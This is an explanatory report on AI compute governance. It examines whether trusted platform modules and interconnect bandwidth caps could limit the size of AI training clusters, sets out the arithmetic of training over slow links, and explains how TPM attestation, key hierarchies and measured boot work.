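# Trusted platform modules as a basis for limiting AI computing clusters in hardware

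## AI clusters and the proposal to limit them in hardware

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security processor on the motherboard of most PCs and servers. It stores cryptographic keys, records which software the machine started, and signs that record so that a remote party can check it. Since 2023, US officials and some researchers have looked for a way to limit, in hardware, how many AI chips a buyer can connect to train large models. TPMs are already widespread. *Privacy Concerns of TPM 2.0* (Loutfi and Jøsang, 2016) puts the count at one billion devices. This raises the question of whether TPMs could help enforce such a limit, or whether enforcement would need new protocols and chips.

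A TPM ordinarily protects its owner's machine against malicious software and outsiders. Using TPMs to limit AI clusters is awkward because the owner is then the party most likely to want the protection to fail, and the owner has physical access to the hardware and plenty of time to open it.

### From a chip to a cluster

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, lists Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs (unrelated to TPMs) and Amazon's Trainium2 among the accelerators at major sites. A server combines several accelerators, commonly eight, with an ordinary host processor, network cards and usually a TPM.

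Data move between accelerators over two kinds of links, both called "interconnect". Inside a server, and in newer designs across a whole rack, accelerators are connected directly to one another. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that the industry still uses as its unit of comparison, can send about 450 gigabytes per second over these direct links. Traffic between servers goes through network cards, cables and switches. A typical H100 server has one network card per accelerator, and each card carries about 50 gigabytes per second. This is a ninth of the speed of the direct links, but the network reaches every other server in the building.

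A cluster is a group of accelerators linked so that they can work on one job. Its size depends on cabling and configuration as much as on how many chips the owner has bought, and the owner can change the cabling and configuration after delivery.

These links matter because of training. A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts by repeating one step many times. Engineers usually run many copies of the model in parallel. In each step, every copy processes its own share of the training data and produces a correction for each parameter. The accelerators must then average the corrections across all the copies, or the copies would become different models.

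For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per correction, one full set of corrections comes to 200 gigabytes. The usual averaging method moves the data twice, once to add up the corrections and once to distribute the result, so with many copies of the model, each copy sends nearly 400 gigabytes per step. If a copy occupies four servers with 32 network cards between them, those cards can send 1,600 gigabytes per second, and the exchange takes about a quarter of a second. Engineers can hide much of that delay by running the exchange during computation. They could not do so on a link a thousand times slower, and expensive chips would sit idle for most of each step.

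Accelerators also exchange data within each copy of the model. This model's parameters alone take up 200 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each copy has to be split across several accelerators. These accelerators pass intermediate results to one another many times in each step, and engineers try to keep that traffic on the fastest links.

The largest installations are now far bigger than this example needs. Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, and its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one unit as the peak performance of one H100. The record in Epoch AI's observed data stood at about 760,000 units in May 2026, at Meta's Prometheus site, and had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The same dataset projects 1.1 million units for Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, and by November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page described that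 site as the world's largest by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Colossus 2 second by electrical power in November, at about 946 megawatts, behind Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at about 1,037.

These figures are for sites, which are not quite the same as clusters. Epoch AI warns that an operator can divide a data centre among many jobs and users, so a site's total is at best a rough upper bound on what one training run there could use. The power figures are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A newer accelerator may count as several H100-equivalents, so the number of H100-equivalents is not the number of physical chips.

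### Hashes, keys and attestation

Every scheme for limiting clusters borrows from the same small stock of cryptography.

A hash function takes data of any length, such as a firmware image, and produces a short output of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to construct two inputs with the same hash if the function is secure. Someone who knows the hash of approved firmware can therefore check a copy by hashing it and comparing the two hashes.

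A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a particular message. The signer has two mathematically related keys. The private key stays secret, ideally inside a chip that never releases it, while anyone may have the public key. The signer makes the signature from the private key and a hash of the message, and anyone with the public key can check it. Nobody can forge a valid signature without the private key, and changing the message makes an existing signature invalid.

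Chip makers use signatures to give devices identities. The maker puts a private key into each device at the factory, then signs a statement, called a certificate, that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device of a given model. Anyone who trusts the maker's public key can then recognise the device.

Attestation builds on this to let a regulator, acting as the verifier, check what firmware a distant accelerator is running. The verifier sends a fresh random number as a challenge. The accelerator hashes its firmware and signs the hash together with the random number. The verifier then checks that the certificate comes from the maker, that the signature is valid, that the number is the one just sent (an old recording would contain a different number) and that the hash is on a list of approved firmware.

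Attestation depends on a root of trust, a component that everyone has to assume works correctly because the verifier cannot check it remotely. If the component that computes the hash reports a false value, the signature on that value will still be valid. The root of trust is usually a small block of circuitry and permanent code, kept simple so that less can go wrong. An owner who extracts its private key can forge attestations that pass verification for a device in any state, or for one that does not exist.

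A valid attestation provides evidence about a device, but it restricts no one unless another mechanism withholds something from devices whose evidence is missing or wrong. The signature also does not show where the device is or what it is connected to.

### Where the proposal came from

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that administers export controls, restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Such rules classify a chip by its specifications, so they do not distinguish a university department with a dozen accelerators from a laboratory with twenty thousand, although the concern is mostly about the laboratory. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues more broadly against relying on export controls alone, because controls must be far-reaching to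 be effective, and far-reaching controls hurt American firms and may encourage supply chains that exclude those firms.

The Bureau of Industry and Security showed some interest in a more targeted control when it revised its rules a year later. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October 2023, includes a list of questions to the public. In the second, the Bureau asks for technical solutions that would keep controlled items "from being used in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" to train large models "with capabilities of concern". The items are chips, controlled under 3A090, and the computers and assemblies containing them, controlled under 4A090. Products with an adequate solution built in could then be exempt from those controls. This gives chip makers a commercial motive to install the limit, since they could sell to customers they could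 not otherwise supply.

The Bureau sketched one approach in which a manufacturer would sell accelerators, host processors and network cards as a set, with up to perhaps 256 accelerators. Devices in the set would communicate with each other at high speed, but their communication with anything outside it would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. To identify which devices belong to the set, each device might give the others a cryptographic signature, using a private key held in its own "tamperproof silicon root-of-trust". Later writers call this a fixed set. An alternative is an adjustable cap, which an authorised party could raise or lower after sale.

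The limit is severe because, as worded, it applies to the product or set as a whole. A set of 256 accelerators would share 1 gigabyte per second, whereas 256 ordinary network cards of the H100 generation could carry about 12,800. In the example of the 100-billion-parameter model, sending nearly 400 gigabytes of corrections out of the set would take almost seven minutes per step, though training methods that exchange data less often would reduce the slowdown. Limiting one direction is enough to obstruct the exchange, because every copy must both send and receive corrections. The other direction could stay fast for loading data or delivering results. A set of 256 H100s amounts to roughly one three-thousandth of the Prometheus site as it stood in May 2026.

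The Bureau's stated aim was to constrain the training of large models of concern while still allowing training at small or medium scale. It asked in particular for designs that would be difficult to circumvent, and for estimates of cost, time to market and demand. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) later extended the deadline for comments from 18 December 2023 to 17 January 2024.

The question does not mention TPMs, and the sketch does not obviously require one. The sketch places a root of trust in every device in the set, whereas a server normally has one TPM for the whole machine.

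Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, addressed the problem in a January 2024 working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, whose subtitle is almost identical to the heading of the Bureau's question. The idea of trading safeguards for market access has also lasted. In December 2024, CNAS (2024) recommended that the Department of Commerce define a set of hardware features and exempt exported chips that have them from new restrictions. Other researchers have since proposed more general mechanisms. The second part of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), for example, explores technical options for a mechanism meant to be auditable, highly secure and deployable by 2027.

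### The open problem

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) make the link to TPMs in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a catalogue of unsolved technical questions that bear on AI policy. In discussing how to enforce restrictions on the use of computing power, they describe RAND's proposal to limit the bandwidth between GPUs and so prevent "many consumer device-chips from being aggregated into a supercomputer". They suggest that such a system might build on existing features such as TPMs or might require "new protocols and new hardware-level features", and they leave the question open. They also report considerable disagreement about whether such solutions are viable, with critics doubting both their confidentiality and their resistance to circumvention.

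The quoted RAND phrase is about consumer chips, which a buyer might collect in bulk as a substitute for restricted ones. The Bureau had asked about the restricted chips themselves. A limit on communication could in principle work for both kinds of chip, but a gaming card in a desktop PC and an accelerator in a rack have different links, and their makers would have different places to put a control.

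Reuel and colleagues cite one source for the suggestion about TPMs, *Recent Trends in Applying TPM to Cloud Computing* (Hosseinzadeh, Sequeiros and colleagues, 2019), which surveys work published between 2013 and 2018. According to its abstract, the survey covers how TPMs are used in the cloud and which threats they mitigate, with special attention to checking the integrity of different layers of software. Neither the abstract nor the keywords mention accelerators or the links between them. The survey is good evidence that a TPM can act as a root of trust for a cloud server, but not that this would help to limit a cluster.

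That step has three parts, and a TPM might manage one without the others.

To limit a cluster, someone must first establish which accelerators are working together. A TPM's records cover only the server it sits in, while a cluster may span thousands of servers, and data can pass between accelerators without going through a TPM. Reuel and colleagues list a version of this as a separate open problem. They ask how to attest remotely to the set of chips in one cluster, especially when a machine's parts are of different kinds or are spread across a network instead of sharing one box.

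Besides detecting that a cluster is too large, a hardware limit needs a component positioned to block or slow the excess traffic, or to keep the accelerators from starting. A TPM is not on the path between accelerators, so it cannot block or slow that traffic itself. If it contributes to enforcement, it will probably do so by withholding a key or piece of evidence that another component needs, and that component must be built not to work without the key or evidence.

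Both of these have to withstand attacks by the cluster's owner. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues describe TPMs as safeguards against software-based attacks, but an owner can also replace firmware, cut traces on a circuit board, swap components and practise on spare machines for months. The technology for physically protecting accelerators is not settled either. A sealed enclosure has to let out a lot of heat and admit very fast data links, and Reuel and colleagues found only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

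## What the limits would be and how far they would restrict training

### The fixed set and the adjustable cap

The Bureau of Industry and Security sketched a fixed set, in which the manufacturer decides before sale which accelerators will work together. Researchers call this group a pod. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, follows the Bureau in proposing a root of trust to protect the connections within a pod. The accelerators would also check for unauthorised changes, such as modified firmware or an extra accelerator in the pod, and stop working if they found any.

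A fixed set is defined by how many accelerators the pod contains and how many bytes per second may cross its boundary. The manufacturer builds in both numbers, presumably under a ceiling that a regulator sets, and they stay the same for the life of the pod, apart from some arrangement for replacing failed accelerators. Inside the pod, the owner can run anything at full speed. The owner can also buy many pods, run a separate job on each, and connect them through the slow links. A fixed set therefore limits the computing power that one tightly connected job can use, but not the owner's total.

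The name comes from the RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that half of their design already exists, because the H100's direct links provide fast communication within a group. No accelerator yet enforces the other half, slow communication outside the group, and Ansari classes such on-chip restrictions as speculative, the lowest of four grades of readiness.

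An adjustable cap limits how many other accelerators each accelerator can exchange data with, but lets the owner choose which ones. In O'Gara and colleagues' version, each accelerator has a cryptographic identity and verifies the identity of any other accelerator before exchanging data with it. It accepts new connections until it reaches the cap. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can authorise a different cap. The accelerators check the current cap periodically and slow or cut their links if it has fallen. A university could rearrange its machines freely under a low cap, and a company with permission for a large training run could receive a higher cap without buying new hardware.

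O'Gara and colleagues are inconsistent about what the cap would limit. They mention the total number of connected accelerators, the total bandwidth between them, and the number of other accelerators each one may connect to. The last of these would not limit the cluster's size, because data can pass through one accelerator to reach others.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes putting the limit in the network equipment rather than in the accelerators. A physical switch on each pod's outside connection would allow either normal speeds, perhaps 400 gigabits per second (50 gigabytes), or only 1 megabit per second (125 kilobytes). Inspectors and security cameras would check the position of the switch. This would work with accelerators already in use, and the paper rates it as feasible in under two years. Ansari also considers external limits on cluster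 size closer to readiness than limits inside chips. But inspectors would need access to the data centre. The parties to a treaty might agree to that, whereas a company that exports accelerators usually has no right to demand it.

All these limits count accelerators or bytes, which are only indirect measures of computing power. By the figures in the same paper, training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model with 405 billion parameters, processed about 2.6 million tokens (word fragments) per second on roughly 16,000 H100s, or about 390 trillion operations per second for each accelerator. At that rate, a pod of 256 H100s would need a little over three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Accelerators four times as fast would need less than ten months. A regulator would therefore have to reduce the permitted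 number with each generation of accelerators. The new number could cover machines already sold if the cap were adjustable, but only new machines if the set were fixed.

### A training step at 1 gigabyte per second

An owner might train a model with 1 trillion parameters in many pods of 256 H100s, with a full copy of the model in each pod. Each copy only just fits, because the parameters and the working values that training keeps alongside them typically take up about 16 of the pod's roughly 20 terabytes of memory. The copies exchange corrections called gradients, which total 2 terabytes at two bytes each, so with the usual averaging method each pod sends about 4 terabytes per training step.

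If the whole pod is limited to 1 gigabyte per second, this takes about 4,000 seconds, or 67 minutes. The computing takes far less time. Each step of the Llama run took 6.2 seconds, using 128 H100s for each copy of the model. A model two and a half times as large, in a pod twice as large, would need a little under 8 seconds per step if each pod processed the same amount of text. A run of 100,000 steps would then take about nine days with unrestricted links and nearly 13 years with restricted ones.

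This result depends on details that a rule would have to specify. If each accelerator, instead of each pod, may send 1 gigabyte per second to the outside, the pod can send 256 gigabytes per second and the exchange takes 16 seconds. Ordinary training would then run at about a third of its normal speed, or half if the exchange overlapped with the computing, and many owners would accept that. An owner could also reduce the traffic by using a server outside the pods to average the gradients and return the result. Each pod would then send only 2 terabytes, and if the per-pod limit applied only to outgoing traffic, the exchange would take about 2,000 seconds.

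The owner can reduce communication time much further by having the pods exchange results less often. If each pod trains alone for 500 steps between exchanges, the same 4 terabytes are sent only once every 500 steps, and communication averages 8 seconds per step. Computing takes about as long, so if the exchange runs in the background during the next 500 steps, the accelerators hardly have to wait. The owner can also store each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which reduces communication to 2 seconds per step. Training would then take only about a quarter longer than with unrestricted links, even if communication and computing did not overlap.

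By this calculation, a limit of 1 gigabyte per second per pod would stop the standard method of training but barely slow the modified one. It is still unclear how much worse a model becomes when its copies communicate so little.

### How well training works over slow links

DiLoCo, by Douillard and colleagues, is a well-known method of this kind. Every pod starts from the same copy of the model and trains it on different data for a set number of steps. It then subtracts the starting parameters from the current ones to find the net change. The pods exchange only these net changes, average them, apply the average to the shared starting copy and repeat the process from the result. Because the pods train on different data, their copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging copies that have drifted far can produce a worse model than synchronizing at every step would.

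Early results suggest that this loss is small but may grow with the size of the model. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model with 500 steps between exchanges, and it performed about as well as one trained the standard way. Jaghouar and colleagues repeated the method with 1.1 billion parameters. For the same amount of computing, their model performed slightly worse than a standard one when exchanges were 125 steps apart, and worse still when they were 500 steps apart. Sani and colleagues reached 7 billion parameters but apparently did not adjust for the amount of computing, so it is hard to tell from their results how much efficiency the method loses.

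If large models tolerate only 125 steps, communication in the trillion-parameter example rises to 32 seconds per step, or 8 seconds with 4-bit numbers. The owner can still do nearly all of it while the chips are computing.

Stronger compression may also be possible. Wang and colleagues' CocktailSGD method sent only some of the gradients, chosen partly at random and partly by size, and stored those in fewer bits. This reduced the data by a factor of 117 without harming the result. However, they tested it on fine-tuning, which adjusts a model that is already trained, and training from scratch may tolerate less compression. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* combines a hundredfold saving from each of two sources, rarer exchanges and compression. It considers a total factor of 10,000 likely to be possible, compared with the 2,000 that the trillion-parameter example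 needs, but warns that simply multiplying the two savings is imprecise.

Later work supports this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) reports that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained models of comparable quality with a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required. It concludes that this undermines the core premise of a fixed set. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that startups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

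Those speeds are mostly below the limit that the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested, which was 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralised training, puts the links between volunteers' machines at under 10 gigabits per second and those between distant data centres at sometimes only hundreds of megabits. Researchers who develop methods for training over the internet are therefore already designing for connections as slow as the limit or slower, for reasons unrelated to evading it.

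The pods can also divide the model itself through pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds a few successive layers and passes its intermediate results to the next pod. The volume of these results depends on the number of tokens, whereas the volume of gradients depends on the number of parameters. Ryabinin and colleagues used a version of this to train models of 1 billion parameters over links of 500 megabits per second while keeping the accelerators busy. If a large model were designed to pass only 5,000 values per token between its layers, a link of 1 gigabyte per second could carry about 100,000 tokens per second, a twenty-sixth of the speed of the Llama run. If the owner could compress the intermediate results by a factor of 26, the link would no longer slow the training.

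These runs are still far smaller than those used to train leading models. Ten billion parameters is about a fortieth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which is itself two years old. Developers also train larger models on more text, and if the amount of text grows in proportion to the parameters, the gap in computing is a factor of about 1,600. Ansari's figure is best read as a minimum, because the survey may have missed larger runs. O'Gara and colleagues put typical frontier training at more than 100,000 H100s, which would make about 390 pods of 256. Averaging 390 copies that have drifted apart for hundreds of steps is harder than averaging a handful, and the claim that it would work for a trillion-parameter model is still an extrapolation. Even so, an authority that relied on the Bureau's number would be counting on it not to work.

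### Lower limits and other checks

The obvious response is to set a lower limit. Standard training of Llama 3.1 405B, with 128 H100s per pod, needs about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A hundredfold reduction of the kind DeepMind achieved would lower that to 1.3 gigabytes per second, close to the Bureau's limit. To train over a link of 1 megabit per second, the owner would have to reduce the traffic about a millionfold.

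The paper chooses a limit of 1 megabit per second because it falls between what training needs and what ordinary use of a finished model needs. It divides the 131 gigabytes per second by 10,000 to allow for low-communication training, which leaves about 13 megabytes per second. The limit is about a hundred times lower than that, so even low-communication training would run about a hundred times too slowly. At 125 kilobytes per second, the limit is still above the 85 kilobytes per second that the paper estimates a pod would need to receive text from users. The paper presents these numbers as an illustration and says that developers would have to help set the real ones.

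For the trillion-parameter model, the communication per training step would be as follows, compared with about 8 seconds of computing.

| Limit on traffic leaving the pod | Exchange at every step | Exchange every 500 steps | Every 500 steps, with 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 gigabytes per second (1 per accelerator) | 16 seconds | 0.03 seconds | under 0.01 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte per second | 67 minutes | 8 seconds | 2 seconds |
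| 500 megabits per second | 18 hours | 2 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 370 days | 18 hours | 4.4 hours |

At 1 megabit per second, even reducing data transfer by the full factor of 10,000 leaves 53 minutes of communication per step. Pipeline parallelism does no better. The narrow model with 5,000 values per token could process only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the owner compressed the data a hundredfold. The Llama run was about 2,000 times faster than the compressed rate.

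This explains much of the disagreement about whether cluster limits will remain useful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* predicts that they will quickly become less effective as training over slow links improves, with at most modest benefits in the near term. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it unlikely that training will ever need as little communication as exchanging text does, but predicts that the limits will need revision. Both can be right, because methods that largely exist could get around a limit of 1 gigabyte per second, while nobody has demonstrated methods that could get around a limit of 1 megabit per second.

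However, a lower limit makes legitimate work harder. At 1 megabit per second, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days. The paper therefore suggests opening the link to full speed periodically, perhaps every 48 hours. An owner could use that opening to exchange gradients, but a pod would complete nearly 28,000 steps of the Llama run in 48 hours, and the DiLoCo experiments already showed some degradation with 500 steps between exchanges. Limiting only outgoing data, which the Bureau's wording would allow, would let models load quickly without these openings.

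The limits could also hinder scientific users, because climate simulations and similar work depend on fast links between many processors. Ansari finds no quantitative analysis of which limits would stop frontier training and still permit legitimate high-performance computing. The calculation that leads to 1 megabit covers only the permitted use of language models, so it does not fill this gap. O'Gara and colleagues list the right pod size and outside bandwidth among their open research questions.

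A very low limit is also easier to undermine with hidden equipment. A hidden connection of 500 megabits per second, comparable to that of a 5G phone, would be 500 times faster than the legal one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore considers enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. An owner who compromised only a few devices could also use them as bridges to carry averaged gradients between pods.

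A limit can be useful without making large training runs impossible. If each step takes four times as long, the owner needs four times as many accelerator-hours for the same result, and must also accept a somewhat worse model and more complicated software. A commercial company might apply for a licence instead. A government that wanted the model badly enough might accept these drawbacks. A fourfold slowdown would be only a weak obstacle to such a government, while a slowdown of several hundred times would be a strong one.

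Limits on links also work better alongside checks that do not depend on communication. Ansari lists monitoring of electricity use, which can reveal a large site but cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing. An owner who keeps 390 pods in one place still draws enough power for all of them. Spreading them over many sites would make each site less conspicuous, but would add the practical difficulties of long-distance connections. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to do the most damage to cluster limits and to attestation of what a cluster is computing, and much less to licences to operate an accelerator and checks on its location.

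### The A800 and H800

Accelerators with deliberately slow links have been sold before. The US export rules of October 2022 controlled accelerators whose processing power exceeded a set threshold and whose interconnect speed reached 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links for the Chinese market. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives their speeds as 400 and 300 gigabytes per second. The 600-gigabyte threshold counts traffic in both directions together, and by that measure the H100 reaches about 900.

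CSIS argues that the Bureau overrated interconnect speed as a chokepoint. Manufacturers could understate the speed of their links, or sell chips with "configurable" speeds and adjust them after the sale. Buyers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, which was inefficient but worked.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed the criteria. According to CSIS, it dropped interconnect speed, lowered the processing power threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 on its own scale, and added a measure of performance relative to chip area. The new rules covered both the A800 and the H800. In its own summary, the Bureau mentions only that simplified paragraphs replace the old definition.

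Interconnect speed may not have disappeared from US controls. In an August 2025 letter to the Department of Commerce, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, listed it among four measures that the Bureau of Industry and Security "already uses today". This is hard to reconcile with CSIS's account, unless the committee meant requirements outside the main definition. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed case-by-case review of some exports to China and Macau and set two technical thresholds, one for processing power and one for memory bandwidth. Accelerators such as Nvidia's H200 fall below both.

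The A800 and H800 provide little evidence about whether a strict cluster limit would work, because their links were still fast. If CSIS's figure for the H800 also counts both directions, each chip could send about 150 gigabytes per second to its neighbours, three times as much as an ordinary network card of that generation. The slower links also did not affect the network between servers that makes a large cluster possible.

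The two products show that a manufacturer will slow down its links if it can then sell to a large market, and the fixed set relies on the same incentive. The adjustable cap has the same problem as configurable speeds, because a speed that can be changed after the sale limits the owner only if the owner cannot change it.

US law also restricts the use of some chips in supercomputers above a certain size, but no hardware enforces this. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, argues that Chinese companies have probably broken this rule. It cites a facility where Tencent installed Nvidia's H20, a chip optimised for running finished models, and the supercomputer on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. This is the think tank's judgement, not a finding by a court or regulator. If it is correct, buyers have built illegal clusters from chips that were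 legal to sell, which a cluster limit in hardware is meant to prevent.

### Inference and reinforcement learning

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, needs very little communication between pods. A pod loads the model once and then only receives and returns text. The estimate of 85 kilobytes per second for a pod of 128 H100s assumes the pod spends nearly all its time reading text, which takes more bandwidth than writing it. The Bureau's limit is about 12,000 times higher, and at that speed Llama 3.1 405B loads in less than 14 minutes. An owner with a thousand pods could run a thousand copies of the model, and the limit would not noticeably slow them.

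Pods of four H100s with very slow outside links could not run the Llama model efficiently, because at two bytes per parameter the model does not fit in the memory of even eight. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions such small pods as a way of restricting the use of large models, but they would also rule out much of the small and medium-scale training that the Bureau wanted to permit. A limit of 1 megabit per second might also make it impractical to generate images and video, which take up far more data than text.

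Reinforcement learning combines inference with ordinary training. A model attempts many tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the total computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the same difficulty for synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training. If most of the computing for training shifts to producing such text, a limit on links will not restrict most of it.

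For the trillion-parameter model, one pod could adjust the parameters while hundreds of others produced attempts and sent out only text and scores. The other pods would periodically need the latest parameters, which come to 2 terabytes. At 1 gigabyte per second, the adjusting pod could send them out in about 33 minutes. Ordinary servers could then copy them to all the other pods, which would need another 33 minutes to load them if the limit also applied to incoming data. The attempts would then come from a model about an hour out of date. Whether this harms the result depends on the training method, but the delay is much smaller than the years that the same limit adds to standard training. If the adjusting pod became a bottleneck, the owner would have to divide its work among several pods and return to low-communication training.

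At 1 megabit per second, sending out the parameters once would take about six months, which would make this arrangement useless. But if the link opens to full speed every 48 hours so that pods can load models, the owner can also use that time to distribute new parameters. To restrict reinforcement learning, an authority would have to control what is sent during these openings, but the network traffic looks the same whether a pod is loading a model to serve users or to produce more training data.

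## How a trusted platform module works

The TPM began as a defence against malware on PCs. Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, trace its design to the late 1990s, when most PCs relied on antivirus programs. An antivirus program cannot verify itself, because malware with the same privileges can switch it off. Malware had also begun to attack firmware and boot code, which antivirus programs rarely check. A TPM keeps its keys and records in separate memory, which software on the main processor cannot read or change directly.

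TPM makers follow a common specification, the *TPM 2.0 Library*, from the Trusted Computing Group, a not-for-profit association that writes standards for trusted hardware. The current edition is version 185, from March 2026. According to the Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), the main addition is support for two cryptographic methods that should withstand quantum computers, including for the keys that identify a TPM and sign its reports. The basic functions were already in the Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019).

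Software on the server sends a command to the TPM by placing it in a buffer. The TPM checks that the command is well formed and that the sender has the necessary authorisation, then carries it out and returns a response. There are more than a hundred commands, such as those to create a key, sign a message or read a counter, and the owner cannot add new ones by loading a program. No command makes the TPM inspect the server's memory, network cards or accelerators, so everything it records about the machine is information that firmware or software sent it.

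A verifier has to trust more than the TPM. The Trusted Computing Group distinguishes three roots of trust: one to store secrets, one to report the machine's state and one to measure it. The TPM provides the first two. Measurement usually starts with the first instructions the host processor runs after a reset, which are outside the TPM.

### Endorsement and attestation keys

Each TPM contains a large random number, the endorsement seed, which never leaves it. The TPM computes its endorsement key, the key pair that serves as its identity, from this seed and a list of parameters such as the algorithm and key length. The same seed and parameters always produce the same pair. The manufacturer can therefore compute the pair at the factory, sign a certificate for the public key and ship the TPM without the key stored in it, which saves memory. The owner's software has the TPM compute the key again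 when needed.

The certificate shows that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, but not which machine the TPM is in. The server's manufacturer can also issue a platform certificate, which links the TPM to a particular machine. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) relies on this second certificate to establish whether a TPM is in the expected device. But the platform certificate only describes the machine as it left the factory, and it does not change if someone later moves the TPM.

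The endorsement key normally only decrypts. The TPM signs reports about the machine with an attestation key, which it creates on request. An attestation key can sign only hashes that the TPM has computed. The TPM starts each of its reports with a fixed value, and an attestation key cannot sign outside data that starts with that value. Without these restrictions, an owner could write a false report and have a genuine TPM sign it.

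A certificate authority needs evidence that a new attestation key is inside a genuine TPM. The endorsement key can decrypt but does not sign, so the authority gives the TPM a secret to decrypt. It picks the secret at random, encrypts it so that only the holder of the endorsement key can recover it, and ties it to the attestation key's identifier. The TPM releases the secret only if it has also loaded the attestation key with that identifier. When the authority receives the right secret, it can conclude that both keys are in the same TPM, and it issues a certificate for the attestation key.

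This procedure is meant to protect privacy. The new certificate can confirm that a key is in a genuine TPM without identifying which one, so different services cannot combine their records about one user. A licensing authority, however, would want to identify the TPM. One TPM can create many attestation keys, so an authority that did not record the endorsement key behind each of them might grant one server the permissions meant for several. The specification allows the authority to record endorsement keys, because it does not require certificates to be anonymous.

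### Who controls the keys

A TPM arranges its keys in four hierarchies, each derived from its own seed. It has little memory, so it encrypts most keys and returns them to the software, which stores them on disk and loads them back into the TPM when needed. Anyone can delete a stored copy, but only the TPM that encrypted it can use it.

| Hierarchy | Who controls it | Main use | When its seed changes |
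|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The server manufacturer's firmware | The firmware's own keys and data | When the firmware authorises a change |
| Endorsement | A "privacy administrator", often the owner | Identifying the TPM | When the firmware authorises a change |
| Storage | The owner, usually through the operating system | Disk encryption and applications | When someone clears the TPM |
| Null | Any user | Temporary keys | At every restart |

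Clearing a TPM removes its current owner. The TPM replaces the storage seed, which makes every key in the storage hierarchy unusable, and deletes the data areas that the owner created. Keys and data areas that belong to the platform hierarchy survive. Anything stored in the TPM that a cluster limit depended on would therefore have to belong to the platform hierarchy, or the owner could erase it.

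The platform hierarchy is only as secure as the firmware. The hierarchy's password is empty after each restart, and the firmware should replace it with a hard-to-guess value before the operating system starts. An owner who installs different firmware can choose the password and so control the hierarchy. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that someone in possession of a machine may be able to change its firmware.

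After too many wrong password guesses, the TPM stops accepting passwords for the protected keys. Its designers had thieves in mind, and the Trusted Computing Group's main example is someone trying to unlock the disk of a stolen computer. Once the rightful owner has the computer back, they can reset the lock with a separate password.

### Measured boot

In a measured boot, each piece of software is hashed before it runs, and the hashes accumulate in the TPM's platform configuration registers (PCRs). A PC's TPM typically has 24 of them. Software cannot write a chosen value into a PCR. Apart from resetting it, which for most PCRs requires a restart, software can only "extend" it:

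PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. Suppose that a server starts in three steps. The first code to run measures the main firmware (m1), the firmware measures the boot loader (m2), and the boot loader measures the operating system (m3). If all three measurements go into one PCR that starts at zero, its successive values are:

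P1 = H(0 ‖ m1)

P2 = H(P1 ‖ m2)

P3 = H(P2 ‖ m3)

Because P3 depends on P2, and P2 on P1, the final value depends on all three measurements and their order. Readers can check this by hand with a toy version that replaces the real hash function with simple arithmetic. It multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits.

| Boot | Measurements | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
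|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12, 45, 78 | 12 | 29 | 81 |
| Boot loader changed | 12, 46, 78 | 12 | 30 | 88 |
| First two steps swapped | 45, 12, 78 | 45 | 27 | 67 |

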